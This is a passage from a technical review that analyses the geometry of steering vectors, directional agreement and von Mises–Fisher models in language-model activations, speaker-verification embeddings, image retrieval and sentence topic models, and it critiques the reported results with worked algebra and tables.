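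Pahde and colleagues also retrained networks to stop using the timestamp. In VGG16, retraining reduced the share of attribution that fell on the timestamp from 0.62 to between 0.54 and 0.60 with directions from four kinds of classifier, and to 0.26 with the difference of means. The difference of means had almost no such advantage in the other two networks, and in ResNet18 it reduced accuracy on clean images from 0.84 to 0.76.

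A classifier's weights are better for detecting a concept, as Pahde and colleagues acknowledge, but a difference of means is better for describing or changing it. The same may be true in language models. Nguyen and Leng cite earlier work in which activation differences steered truthfulness much better than classifier directions did.

### Why some behaviours steer badly

A well-estimated direction can still steer poorly. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to examine how steering effects vary across inputs. They computed raw mean differences for 40 data sets of two-option questions and added them to the activations of two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They measured the logit of the answer showing the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer, and defined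 steerability as the slope of this logit difference against steering strength.

Steerability varied widely within every data set. In several, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the questions. Part of the variation came from the answer format. For example, some vectors worked better when the desired answer was B, even though the training data used each letter equally often. Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model were usually easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77 across data sets, so Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the data set.

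Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for that property in the activation differences. They used 36 of these data sets and layer 13 of the same Llama model, with 250 pairs to build each vector and 500 questions to test it. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across data sets. Data sets with higher directional agreement, measured as the average cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector, had larger steering effects and fewer questions with the opposite effect.

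Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, extends the analysis and finds statistically significant rank correlations between agreement and both outcomes. With 36 data sets, a correlation of about 0.33 is significant at the 5% level, so significance alone does not show that agreement is a strong predictor.

### Directional agreement as dispersion

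Directional agreement is almost exactly R̄. If the differences, scaled to length one, have average ū, their average cosine with any unit vector m is ū·m. When m is the mean direction, this equals ‖ū‖, which is R̄. When m is the direction of the raw mean difference, it equals R̄ times the cosine of the angle between that direction and the mean direction, a factor of 0.999 when the angle is 3°. Braun and colleagues' finding therefore means that behaviours steer better when the spherical variance of their activation differences, 1 − R̄, is lower.

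The norms give a rough estimate of R̄. The length of the mean difference equals the average of ‖dᵢ‖ cos θᵢ, where θᵢ is the angle between difference i and the mean. If norms and angles are unrelated, the average norm divided by the length of the mean difference is about 1/R̄. Braun's thesis reports ratios near 2 for the most steerable data sets and above 4 for the least steerable.

| | Most steerable data sets | Least steerable data sets |
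|---|---|---|
| Average norm ÷ length of the mean difference | about 2 | above 4 |
| Implied R̄ | about 0.5 | below 0.25 |
| Implied typical angle to the steering vector | about 60° | above 75° |
| Implied average cosine between two differences | about 0.25 | below 0.06 |
| Questions moved the wrong way | 9.5% to 22.5% | around half |

Even for behaviours that steer well, the activation difference for a typical pair points 60° away from the steering vector. The norms of these differences seem to matter less. Their distribution has a single peak in every data set, and its spread relative to its mean is similar for steerable and unsteerable behaviours. The thesis concludes that steering fails mainly because the differences disagree in direction, rather than because they vary in size.

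Low agreement need not mean that the model represents the behaviour incoherently. The two prompts in a pair also end in different letters. If the concept contributes a fixed vector of length c to every difference, and the letters contribute a perpendicular vector of length t whose sign depends on which letter is the desired answer, the letters cancel in the average but still lower the agreement:

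R̄ = c/√(c² + t²).

If the letter component is 1.7 times as long as the concept component, R̄ is 0.5, and if it is 3.9 times as long, R̄ is 0.25, even though the concept component is identical in every pair. The differences would also form two clusters instead of the single round cluster that a vMF model assumes.

The thesis also finds that steering success correlates with a related predictor, the distance between the two groups along the steering vector relative to their spread. Groups that overlapped along the steering vector were fully separate along directions from linear discriminant analysis, but this is uninformative because the directions were fitted to the same 1,000 activations that were projected onto them. In 4,096 dimensions, some direction will perfectly separate almost any labelling of that many activations.

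### How many pairs are enough

Braun's thesis measured how quickly the estimate converges as pairs are added. For each data set, it computed a reference vector from 500 pairs, then drew 25 subsets of each smaller size and took the cosine between each subset's vector and the reference. For most data sets, the cosine exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. The estimate converged faster for more steerable behaviours.

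R̄ accounts for this result. If the norms are similar, a subset of m pairs from the 500 should have a cosine with the reference of about

1/√(1 + (1 − R̄²)(1/m − 1/500)/R̄²).

| R̄ | 15 pairs | 100 pairs | 150 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

These values fit the measurements, so the speed of convergence is not independent evidence that agreement predicts steering. The cosines also slightly overestimate accuracy, because the reference includes the subset. For R̄ = 0.25 and 150 pairs, the cosine with the true direction would be about 0.95 instead of 0.97.

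An angular error of about 10° requires 100 pairs when R̄ is 0.5 and about 480 when it is 0.25. Using the same number of pairs for every concept will therefore give much more precise estimates of some directions than of others, and a split-half check will show which.

### What correlation across data sets cannot show

A correlation across 36 data sets does not show that raising agreement would improve steering. As the thesis notes, agreement and steering success could both depend on a third factor, such as how coherently the model represents each behaviour.

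The thesis also contains evidence against a simple causal link between R̄ and steering. Its vectors came from seven types of prompt, some of which added an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. When the prompts had instructions and no answer letter, ten pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 on most data sets, which implies an R̄ of at least 0.7. But these vectors steered no better than the others. One likely reason is that the same instruction precedes every question, so its wording adds the same component to every difference. This raises R̄ without bringing the vector closer to the behaviour. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the instruction prompts, because the test questions had the same format as the prompts without instructions.

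Vectors computed for the same behaviour from different prompt types had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but for many of these prompt types the steering effects had correlations above 0.8 across data sets. Nearly perpendicular vectors can therefore succeed and fail on the same behaviours, so it is hard to claim that a concept has one true direction. Because the vectors depend on the prompt format, R̄ is comparable only between data sets with the same format.

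Length also complicates the correlation between agreement and effect size, because Braun and colleagues added the mean difference without rescaling it. Its length is about R̄ times the average norm, so with equal norms, the vector added for a behaviour with R̄ = 0.5 is twice as long as for one with R̄ = 0.25. Some of the correlation is therefore automatic. The share of questions moved the wrong way depends less on length, so its correlation with agreement is better evidence.

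The data sets are not fully independent either. Tan and colleagues' 40 data sets, which include these 36, contain three on accepting changes to one's goals and three on coordinating with copies or other AI systems. All the results on agreement come from one layer of one 2023 model answering multiple-choice questions.

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) studied written answers instead. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from personality traits to imitations of public figures, and had GPT-4.1 score the results. The separation between positive and negative examples did not predict the scores (r = −0.045, p = 0.76). With 50 behaviours, the 95% interval for this correlation runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, which rules out a strong relationship but not a modest one.

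This is weak evidence against directional agreement, because separation is a different quantity from R̄. Bas and Novak describe separation in one place as a difference between activations and in another as a difference in how strongly the examples express the trait. They also used the final score as their outcome, which partly measures how readily the model shows a trait without steering.

The dispersion account also fits well with their observation that the mean difference became shorter but steered better as they added examples. The small-sample bias of R̄ would produce this shortening. With R = 0.25 and norms of one, the mean difference from ten pairs has a typical length of 0.40, which falls towards 0.25 as more pairs are added. A long mean difference from few pairs can therefore be a sign of noise.

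### Uneven steering along a good direction

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang et al., 2026) argues that steering would vary between prompts even if the direction were well estimated. It assumes that the difference between two activations is a sum of contributions from many concepts, which overlap because a model can have more concepts than dimensions.

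For each prompt, the paper defines an axis from the current activation to one that expresses the target concept. A steering vector built from other prompts has a part along this axis and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part helps if it favours the target concept and hinders if it favours competing ones. Different mixtures of concepts can produce the same axis, so one cannot tell from the axis whether the perpendicular part will help or hinder. The name refers to a cylinder around the axis, with some sectors that respond to steering and others that resist it.

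They tested the idea on 100 concepts in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. When they shrank the perpendicular part of the steering vector, the concept appeared only at higher steering strengths, and the text stayed coherent for longer. They read this as support for the two separate roles. But shrinking the perpendicular part also shortens the whole vector. If the vector is 60° from the axis, removing that part halves the vector's length. The shortening alone could produce both effects, without any cylindrical structure.

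Another test compared pairs of prompts. If the axis determined how a prompt responds, prompts with similar axes should need similar steering strengths before the concept appears. The correlation between the cosine of two prompts' axes and the gap in their required strengths was −0.034, which is indistinguishable from zero. This supports the claim that similar differences do not guarantee similar responses, but it is not evidence for a cylinder in particular. The correlation could also be weak because prompts differ in how close the model already is to expressing the concept, or because the automated scoring is noisy.

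The result is compatible with Braun and colleagues' finding. R̄ describes a whole data set and can help predict which behaviours steer well on average, while Gao and colleagues compare individual prompts for the same concept. Even when R̄ is high, a researcher who needs steering to work on every prompt would have to test it on individual prompts.

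## Benchmarks on length-normalised embeddings

A single vMF distribution describes residual-stream states poorly, but matching or grouping vectors may not require an accurate density. Benchmarks with known answers can test whether a poorly fitting model still works for these tasks. Most of them use embeddings, the vectors that a network outputs to represent a whole recording, image or sentence. Many of these networks were trained with a loss based on cosine similarity, which favours directional models.

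### Gaussian scoring in speaker recognition

A speaker verification system decides whether two recordings come from the same person. A neural network turns each recording into an embedding, typically with a few hundred entries, and a scoring rule compares the two embeddings. The usual performance measure is the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal.

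The classic scoring rule is probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA). It assumes that each speaker has a mean vector y, which follows a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix B, and that the speaker's recordings follow a Gaussian distribution around y with covariance matrix W. Researchers estimate both matrices from recordings with known speakers. The score for embeddings x₁ and x₂ is

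log [p(x₁, x₂ | same speaker) / (p(x₁) p(x₂))].

Suppose the overall mean is zero and both matrices are diagonal, and let a given coordinate have variance b between speakers and w within a speaker. The Gaussian densities then imply that the product of the two embeddings' entries in that coordinate has weight b/(w(w + 2b)) in the score. This weight is 4.8 if b = 1 and w = 0.1, but only 0.08 if the two variances are swapped. PLDA therefore gives more weight to coordinates that vary between speakers but little within each speaker, whereas cosine similarity weights all coordinates equally. If b and w are the same for every coordinate, PLDA's score for unit vectors is a constant plus a positive multiple of the cosine.

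Speaker-recognition researchers scale embeddings to length one because this makes them better fit the Gaussian assumptions of probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA). Brümmer, Swart and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Spherical Discriminant Analysis*, credit this finding to a 2011 study by Garcia-Romero and Espy-Wilson. They also note that scaling violates PLDA's assumption that every speaker's embeddings have the same spread, because it removes all variation along the radius, which points in a different direction for each speaker.

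### Scoring with vMF distributions

Brümmer and colleagues replaced both Gaussians with vMF distributions. In their model, PSDA, each speaker has a direction z and the speaker's recordings follow a vMF distribution around z with concentration κ. If the speakers' directions are uniform over the sphere, the likelihood ratio for two recordings is

C(κ)² / [C(0) C(κ‖x₁ + x₂‖)],

where C is the vMF normalising constant. The squared length of x₁ + x₂ is 2 + 2 cos θ, and C falls as its argument grows, so the ratio rises with the cosine. This version of PSDA therefore ranks pairs exactly as cosine similarity does and must have the same equal error rate.

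*Toroidal Probabilistic Spherical Discriminant Analysis* (Silnova, Brümmer and colleagues, 2022) restored some of PLDA's flexibility to the model. Its version, T-PSDA, builds a recording's mean direction from several hidden unit vectors, each in its own subspace. Some of these vectors represent the speaker and others the recording conditions. The score uses only the speaker subspaces, so it can ignore dimensions that carry little information about the speaker.

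The two papers used the same network on VoxCeleb, a collection of speech from online videos. Silnova and colleagues also tested on a 2021 evaluation by NIST, the US standards agency. The table gives equal error rates in percent, without further score normalisation.

| Scoring rule | VoxCeleb, original test | VoxCeleb, hard test | NIST 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 1.10 | 2.13 | 9.18 |
| PLDA on all 256 entries | 4.47 | 6.80 | 7.88 |
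| PLDA after reduction to 100 dimensions | 1.34 | 2.69 | 7.78 |
| PSDA | 1.10 | 2.13 | not reported |
| T-PSDA | 1.07 | 2.16 | 6.16 |

On VoxCeleb, scoring with the vMF distribution was no better than plain cosine scoring. PLDA did much worse on the full embeddings, mainly because about half of their dimensions barely varied, which made the covariance matrix hard to estimate. Reducing the embeddings to 100 principal components removed most of the gap.

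On NIST, T-PSDA's error rate was a third below that of cosine and a fifth below that of PLDA. The gain over cosine must come mainly from the subspaces, since Silnova and colleagues report that PSDA, which lacks them, could not beat cosine there. The gain over PLDA is harder to explain, because they chose T-PSDA's subspaces by a step-by-step search, on data they do not specify, but set PLDA's to 100 dimensions. They report that some other T-PSDA configurations did considerably worse. A fairer test would choose PLDA's subspaces by the same kind of search.

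The network for VoxCeleb was trained on the same kind of recordings as the test, whereas NIST was a new domain. These results are consistent with the conjecture by Li, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Back-ends Selection for Deep Speaker Embeddings*, that cosine is better within a domain and PLDA is better across domains.

### The effect of the training loss

The choice between cosine and PLDA also depends on the loss used to train the network. An ordinary softmax loss scores each training speaker by the dot product of the embedding with that speaker's weight vector. A cosine-based loss first scales both vectors to length one, so the score is s cos θ, where s is a scale factor and θ is the angle between the vectors. One common type of large-margin loss adds a margin m to this angle for the correct speaker, replacing cos θ with cos(θ + m), so the network has to bring that speaker's embeddings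 closer together to get the same score.

Brümmer and colleagues point out that s cos θ is also, up to a constant, the log density of a vMF distribution with concentration s. Without a margin, the cosine-based loss therefore trains the network to produce embeddings that a mixture of equally concentrated vMF distributions can classify.

Wang, Lee and Liu (2022), in *Scoring of Large-Margin Embeddings for Speaker Verification*, compared five networks trained with large-margin losses and two trained with ordinary softmax. They also tried a diagonal PLDA, which ignores correlations between coordinates within a speaker. All the embeddings had length one. These are the equal error rates on the original VoxCeleb test:

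| Training loss | Cosine | PLDA | Diagonal PLDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin, five networks | 1.14–1.28 | 1.56–2.53 | 1.02–1.18 |
| Ordinary softmax, better network | 3.41 | 2.46 | 2.76 |
| Ordinary softmax, older network | 6.86 | 3.23 | 5.81 |

Cosine scoring beat full PLDA in every large-margin network and lost to it in both softmax networks, and the pattern was the same on the two other test sets. In the older softmax network, most dimensions varied more between recordings of one speaker than between speakers' means, so it was important to give the noisy dimensions less weight. In the large-margin network examined, the reverse was true in every dimension.

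Diagonal PLDA had a lower equal error rate than cosine scoring for all seven networks on all three test sets. Estimating how much each coordinate varies therefore helped even after training that favours cosine. Part of the advantage may come from centring, because PLDA subtracts the overall mean and cosine scoring, as Wang and colleagues define it, does not. Separately, scaling the embeddings to length one reduced PLDA's errors in almost all the systems they checked.

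Cosine scoring has since become common for large-margin embeddings. *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Back-End for Speaker Verification* (2026) describes it as a simple baseline well matched to these embeddings, but does not claim that it outperforms PLDA in general.

### Several recordings of one speaker

A system often has several recordings of a known speaker. The simplest approach is to average their embeddings and take the cosine between the average and the new recording, but this cosine depends on the number of recordings. If a speaker's embeddings have a true average vector of length R, the typical cosine between a new recording and the average of n others is

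R² / √(R² + (1 − R²)/n).

For R² = 0.6, the expected cosine is 0.60 with one known recording and 0.75 with ten, so one threshold can't suit both. Similarly, an activation will have a higher cosine with a concept vector built from 500 examples than with one built from ten, even if it expresses both concepts equally well.

In *Probabilistic Back-ends for Online Speaker Recognition and Clustering*, Sholokhov, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023) measured this effect on two-second recordings, using large-margin embeddings. They use "spherical PLDA" to mean a PLDA whose Gaussians spread equally in all directions.

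| Scoring rule | One known recording | Ten known recordings | All trials, one threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the average embedding | 4.98 | 0.83 | 2.85 |
| PSDA | 4.85 | 0.78 | 2.08 |
| Spherical PLDA | 4.98 | 0.78 | 1.99 |
| Full PLDA | 4.74 | 1.08 | 2.06 |

The probabilistic models account for the number of recordings, so they did much better than cosine when all trials shared one threshold. But the Gaussian with equal spread did as well as the vMF model. Sholokhov and colleagues recommend spherical PLDA, partly because it avoids the numerical problems of Bessel functions.

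PSDA and spherical PLDA also nearly tied on diarization, the task of working out who spoke when in a recording. With the same clustering algorithm, their error rates were 3.34% and 3.32%. A simpler algorithm that assigned each segment outright to one speaker had an error rate of 3.63% with cosine similarity and 6.58% with spherical PLDA. Sholokhov and colleagues suggest that spherical PLDA did worse here because PLDA assumes independent recordings, whereas segments of one meeting share a room and a microphone. Tokens from one document would violate the assumption in the same way.

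In *SphereVBx*, Pálka, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced PLDA with T-PSDA in a diarization system and left the other components unchanged. The average error over seven benchmarks fell from 22.7% to 22.1%. A version with no trained subspace, which is closely related to cosine scoring, reached 22.2%, so most of this small gain did not require the more flexible model. In a stronger system, tested on eight benchmarks, the average fell from 12.65% to 12.52% with T-PSDA and to 12.48% with a version without a trained subspace. But they had also changed how the system handles short segments and assigns speakers, so the vMF model may not be the cause of the improvement.

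The version without a trained subspace is described as parameter-free and sets κ to 1, which would give an almost uniform distribution in 256 dimensions. But the stronger system multiplies κ by a tuned factor of more than 10, so the nominal value is a poor measure of how concentrated the embeddings are.

### Image classification and retrieval

In *von Mises–Fisher Loss*, Scott, Gallagher and Mozer (2021) compared losses for training image networks. They tuned each loss separately, then trained five networks with the chosen settings. Their own loss treats the network's output as a vMF distribution whose mean direction is the output's direction and whose κ is the output's norm. The network averages its predictions over ten random draws from this distribution, so an output with a small norm gives less confident predictions.

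Accuracy differed little between the three losses on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. It was 69.2% with ordinary softmax, 70.6% with a cosine loss and 69.9% with the vMF loss. The standard error for the cosine loss was 0.5 points.

The retrieval tests required networks to find other images of the same class, using classes that were absent from training. Scott and colleagues also tested the softmax networks with cosine similarity in place of Euclidean distance, which separates the effect of normalising from that of the loss. The scores are mean average precision in percent:

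| Images | Softmax, Euclidean distance | Softmax, cosine | Cosine loss | vMF loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 21.3 | 23.2 | 24.6 | 27.2 |
| Birds | 20.0 | 21.4 | 22.8 | 22.1 |
| Online products | 39.7 | 42.1 | 44.3 | 38.3 |

Ignoring the norm at test time added 1.4 to 2.4 points without retraining. Training with a cosine loss added another 1.4 to 2.2 points. Replacing the cosine loss with the vMF loss changed the score by +2.6, −0.7 and −6.0 points, so it did not reliably help. Scott and colleagues suspect that the vMF loss did badly on the product images because it relies on an approximation that gets worse with many classes. That data set has 9,620 training classes.

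The vMF loss had a clearer advantage in calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the average gap between the two was 20.6 percentage points with softmax, 21.8 with the cosine loss and 7.9 with the vMF loss. But rescaling the scores by one number fitted on held-out images reduced the softmax gap to 2.2 points and left the vMF gap at 8.0. The vMF loss is therefore better calibrated only when there are no held-out data to fit this correction.

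The calibration result also depends on keeping the norm, because the norm represents uncertainty in the vMF loss. The norm was informative even in networks trained with the cosine loss, which does not depend on it. On CIFAR-100, a correct prediction had a larger norm than an incorrect one 84% of the time, compared with 66% for softmax networks. Normalising improved retrieval but removed this information about whether a prediction was likely to be correct.

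### Gaussian and vMF topics on the same sentences

Researchers often justify clustering with a vMF mixture by the shape of the data. *SiamMM* (2025), for example, argues that a vMF mixture suits image embeddings better than a Gaussian mixture because normalised vectors lie on a sphere. In a recent study of text, researchers tested this kind of claim by fitting both distributions to the same vectors.

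*vMF Sentence LDA* (Kobayashi, Murayama and Izumi, 2026) introduces a topic model that describes each document as a mixture of topics, assigns each sentence to one topic, and models the sentence embeddings in each topic with a vMF distribution. The paper compares this model with a Gaussian version on ten collections of newsgroup posts and newspaper articles, with 10, 20 and 30 topics and five runs of each combination. The score was the accuracy of a simple classifier that predicted a document's category from its topic proportions.

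The vMF model beat a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix in all 30 combinations, by 22.4 percentage points on average. This is weak support for the directional model, because the gap fell to 0.8 points when the Gaussian had a diagonal covariance matrix and to 0.0 when it had equal spread in all directions. The equal-spread Gaussian was ahead in 10 of the 30 combinations.

Without normalisation, the same equal-spread Gaussian was 3.7 points behind the vMF model and never ahead. The vMF model's advantage here therefore came entirely from normalising the embeddings.

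The algebra predicts this tie, because an equal-spread Gaussian restricted to unit length is a vMF distribution, with κ equal to the length of the Gaussian's mean divided by its variance per coordinate. A Gaussian fitted to a cluster of unit vectors has a mean of length R̄ and a variance of (1 − R̄²)/d per coordinate. For R̄ = 0.5 and d = 384, the size of the main encoder's embeddings, this gives a κ of 256.0, compared with 255.8 from the usual vMF estimate. The log densities of the two models differ by almost the same constant for every cluster, so the models assign vectors to clusters in nearly the same way, provided the Gaussian has a separate variance for each cluster.

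The Gaussian with a full covariance matrix failed partly because it had too few sentences to estimate its roughly 74,000 parameters per topic. In 24 of the 30 combinations, a typical topic had fewer sentences than the embedding has dimensions. But a shortage of sentences doesn't fully explain the failure, because the model was still 17.5 points behind in the combination with the most data, about 31 sentences per dimension.

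An earlier study reported good results for a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix, but Kobayashi and colleagues found that the study's released code used a diagonal matrix at a key step. When they substituted the full matrix, accuracy on newsgroup posts about sports fell from 89.1% to 56.1%. The result of comparing "Gaussian" and "directional" methods can therefore depend mostly on which covariance matrix the Gaussian uses.

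Topics with a higher fitted κ tended to cover fewer categories, with an average rank correlation between κ and breadth of −0.60 to −0.69. In one run, κ was 267 for a topic on Unix windowing software and 140 for a broader topic on interface elements, which correspond to R̄ values of about 0.51 and 0.33. Ranking topics by R̄ would give the same correlation.

The study's sentence encoders are of a type usually trained with a cosine-based loss, so the conditions favoured directional models. Kobayashi and colleagues also left out simpler clustering methods such as k-means, so the study does not show whether either topic model improves on them.

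### From embeddings to internal activations

The results that follow from algebra, such as the nearly equal performance of vMF and equal-spread Gaussian models, do not depend on the training loss, so they should also hold for internal activations.

Cosine's success in speaker recognition may not carry over to language model activations. It depended on losses that pulled recordings of the same speaker together, and a language model's usual training does not directly pull together middle-layer activations for the same concept. The speaker networks trained with ordinary softmax are probably a closer comparison, and on their embeddings cosine made up to 2.4 times as many errors as PLDA. Even this comparison is imperfect, because those networks still learned to separate speakers at the layer that supplied the embeddings.

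Full PLDA is rarely practical for activations. Wang and colleagues estimated it from 300,000 recordings of 5,985 speakers, whereas a study of concepts may have only a few hundred examples per concept. Diagonal PLDA has far fewer parameters and may be worth trying. It would reduce the weight of large coordinates that vary within every concept, which plain cosine cannot do. But it depends on the choice of coordinates, and activations may vary most along directions that combine many coordinates.

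The benefit of normalising is also uncertain. When an encoder is trained on cosine similarity, the loss does not depend on the norm, so discarding it is likely to remove noise. An activation's norm is more likely to matter, and running the same classification or clustering task on both raw and normalised activations would help show whether it does.

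## Steering experiments that separate angle from length

Steering is a more direct way than classification or clustering to test whether the norm matters, because a researcher can change an activation's angle and norm separately while the model runs and see how the output changes.

### What addition does to an activation

The usual method adds a multiple of a unit concept direction μ to the activation x:

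y = x + λμ.

Let r be the norm of x and θ its angle to μ. The part of x along μ has length r cos θ, and the part perpendicular to μ has length r sin θ. Addition changes only the part along μ, so the new norm r′ and the new angle θ′ satisfy

r′ = √(r² + 2λr cos θ + λ²) and tan θ′ = r sin θ / (r cos θ + λ).

The same λ therefore affects different activations differently. With λ = 10:

| Activation before | After addition | Change in norm |
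|---|---|---|
| Norm 10, 90° from μ | Norm 14.1, 45° from μ | +41% |
| Norm 20, 90° from μ | Norm 22.4, 63° from μ | +12% |
| Norm 10, 120° from μ | Norm 10, 60° from μ | none |

Adding a multiple of μ doesn't change the part of the activation perpendicular to μ, so r′ sin θ′ = r sin θ and the norm is multiplied by sin θ / sin θ′. An activation that starts perpendicular to μ becomes 5% longer if addition raises its cosine with μ to 0.3, 15% longer at 0.5 and 40% longer at 0.7.

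### Rotation with the norm restored

The alternative is to move the activation's direction along the great circle towards μ, which is the shortest path on the sphere, and then multiply by the original norm:

y = r [sin((1 − t)θ)/sin θ · x/r + sin(tθ)/sin θ · μ].

At t = 0 nothing changes, and at t = 1 the activation points along μ. In between, the activation's angle to μ is (1 − t)θ. With t = 0.5, the first activation in the table also ends up at 45° to μ, but its norm is still 10.

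Addition and rotation both keep the activation in the plane that contains x and μ. When they turn x by the same angle, their results therefore differ only in norm, and rescaling the sum to the original norm gives the same vector as rotation. If the next part of the network starts with RMSNorm, the output of that RMSNorm is the same for both methods.

### Spherical Steering

*Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) uses this rotation to make language models more truthful. The target direction is the raw mean difference between last-token activations for correct and incorrect answers. Additive steering uses the same kind of vector, so the target is not specific to directional methods. A gate then sets how far to rotate each activation.

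The method was tested on TruthfulQA. The MC1 score is the percentage of questions for which the model gives the best correct answer a higher probability than every incorrect one. For written answers, two trained judge models rate truthfulness and informativeness, and the main score is the percentage of answers rated truthful multiplied by the percentage rated informative.

| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MC1 | Llama, written answers | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MC1 | Qwen, written answers |
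|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 34.15 | 48.24 | 35.87 | 74.40 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 38.31 | 38.93 | 43.33 | 76.94 |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | 35.99 | 49.66 | 40.16 | 67.95 |
| Spherical Steering | 49.95 | 54.63 | 48.71 | 77.84 |

The 14-point lead over addition on Llama is far too large to be sampling error on 817 questions. Gains on other multiple-choice tests were uneven. Accuracy at choosing the ending of a short story rose from 74.7% to 89.1%, but accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose only from 60.6% to 62.1%.

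Preserving the norm did not prevent damage from strong steering. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, raising the maximum strength from 0.4 to 1.0 raised MC1 from 32.4% to 46.2%. The truthfulness of written answers rose from 49% to 97%, but their informativeness fell from 97% to 12%. The combined score peaked at a strength of 0.5.

### The gate and the vMF distribution

You and colleagues derive their gate from the vMF density. They place one distribution at μ for truthful activations and another at −μ for untruthful ones, with the same κ. The normalising constants cancel, so if c is the activation's cosine with μ, the probability of "untruthful" minus the probability of "truthful" is

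δ = (e^(−κc) − e^(κc)) / (e^(κc) + e^(−κc)) = −tanh(κc).

The gate leaves the activation unchanged if δ is below a threshold τ. Above τ, the rotation fraction is t = α(δ − τ)/(1 − τ), where α is the maximum strength. You et al. give this reduction to tanh themselves, and recommend fixing κ at about 20 and tuning τ and α.

The method therefore does not estimate a concentration from the activations, and in practice κ sets how smoothly the gate opens. As a vMF parameter, a κ of 20 in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would mean an R̄ of about 0.005, which is an almost uniform distribution. A κ fitted to directions with an R̄ of 0.5 would be about 2,730 and would turn the gate into an on–off switch at a cosine of almost zero. With κ = 20, τ = 0.3 and α = 0.8, the method leaves an activation with a cosine of −0.01 unchanged and rotates one with a cosine of −0.05 by about 49°.

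Two distributions at opposite poles also describe the data poorly. Activations for true and false answers share a large component, so the two groups usually lie close together, and a cosine of zero may not separate them. If the shared component gives every activation a cosine of about 0.05 with μ, the gate with these settings stays closed for both true and false answers.

You et al. tested the gate by comparing rotation with and without it on Qwen at a range of strengths. Even without the gate, rotation outperformed the additive methods. With the gate, multiple-choice accuracy stayed high over a wider range of strengths. The quality of written answers was stable even at α = 1 with the gate, but fell sharply above α = 0.6 without it.

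This is good evidence that selective steering helps, but not evidence for the vMF distribution. The comparison only removed the gate. It did not replace the gate with another function of the cosine, such as a straight line with a cutoff, or add the same gate to additive steering.

### Why norm preservation was thought to matter

You et al. attribute their gains largely to preserving the norm. They found that the average norms for true and false answers differ by less than 1% at every layer of Llama, and infer that truthfulness must lie in the direction. They also measured effective rank, which summarises how many dimensions a set of activations occupies. At the same loss of effective rank, multiple-choice accuracy was 8 to 10 points higher with ungated rotation than with addition.

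Equal norms suggest that the norm carries little information about truthfulness, but they don't show that changing the norm does harm. The rank comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the norm either, because two methods with the same loss of rank may have turned the activations by different angles. According to the appendix, a threshold of 0.999 disabled the gate, but in the paper's formula this threshold stops nearly all steering, so the value is probably a misprint.

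### Norms in seven models

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested the two claims separately. They used seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and steered three quarters of the way through each network. Their four data sets covered truthfulness (TruthfulQA), sentiment (SST-2 and IMDB) and toxicity (CivilComments).

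The first step was to measure how much norms vary across ten collections of text. The table gives the standard deviation of the norms as a percentage of their mean for five of the models.

| Model | Last prompt token | Generated tokens | All prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 12.5% | 140.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 8.8% | 89.6% | 126.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 15.7% | 149.6% |
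| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 11.0% | 478.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 21.1% | 99.6% |

Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that Gemma differs because it also normalises the output of each sub-layer before adding it to the residual stream. In Llama and Qwen, the large variation over all prompt tokens comes partly from the first token, whose norm is unusually large.

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) proposes another norm-preserving method and assumes that norms at a given layer are tightly concentrated. This assumption is reasonable for the last prompt token in Llama and Qwen, but not in Gemma. A rotation doesn't need the assumption because it can restore each activation's own norm.

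These figures also show when normalising before averaging matters. If norms are independent of directions, their variation multiplies the sampling variance of a raw average of last-token activations by about 1.01 in the Llama and Qwen models and 1.28 in Gemma. When the average covers all prompt tokens, the factor is about 3 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 24 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

### Probes on directions and norms

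A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of its inputs. For each model and data set, Aparin and Gaintseva trained one probe on the raw activations, one on the activations scaled to length one, and one on the activations' lengths alone. A random guess would be right about half the time.

| Model and data set | Norm only | Raw activation | Unit-length activation |
|---|---|---|---|
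| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TruthfulQA | 53.8% | 81.6% | 81.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, SST-2 | 45.2% | 92.0% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, TruthfulQA | 57.9% | 70.1% | 70.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, TruthfulQA | 51.7% | 57.6% | 58.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, IMDB | 51.1% | 75.4% | 74.5% |

Across all 28 combinations, normalising never changed accuracy by more than 0.9 percentage points. Norm-only probes scored between 45.2% and 57.9%.

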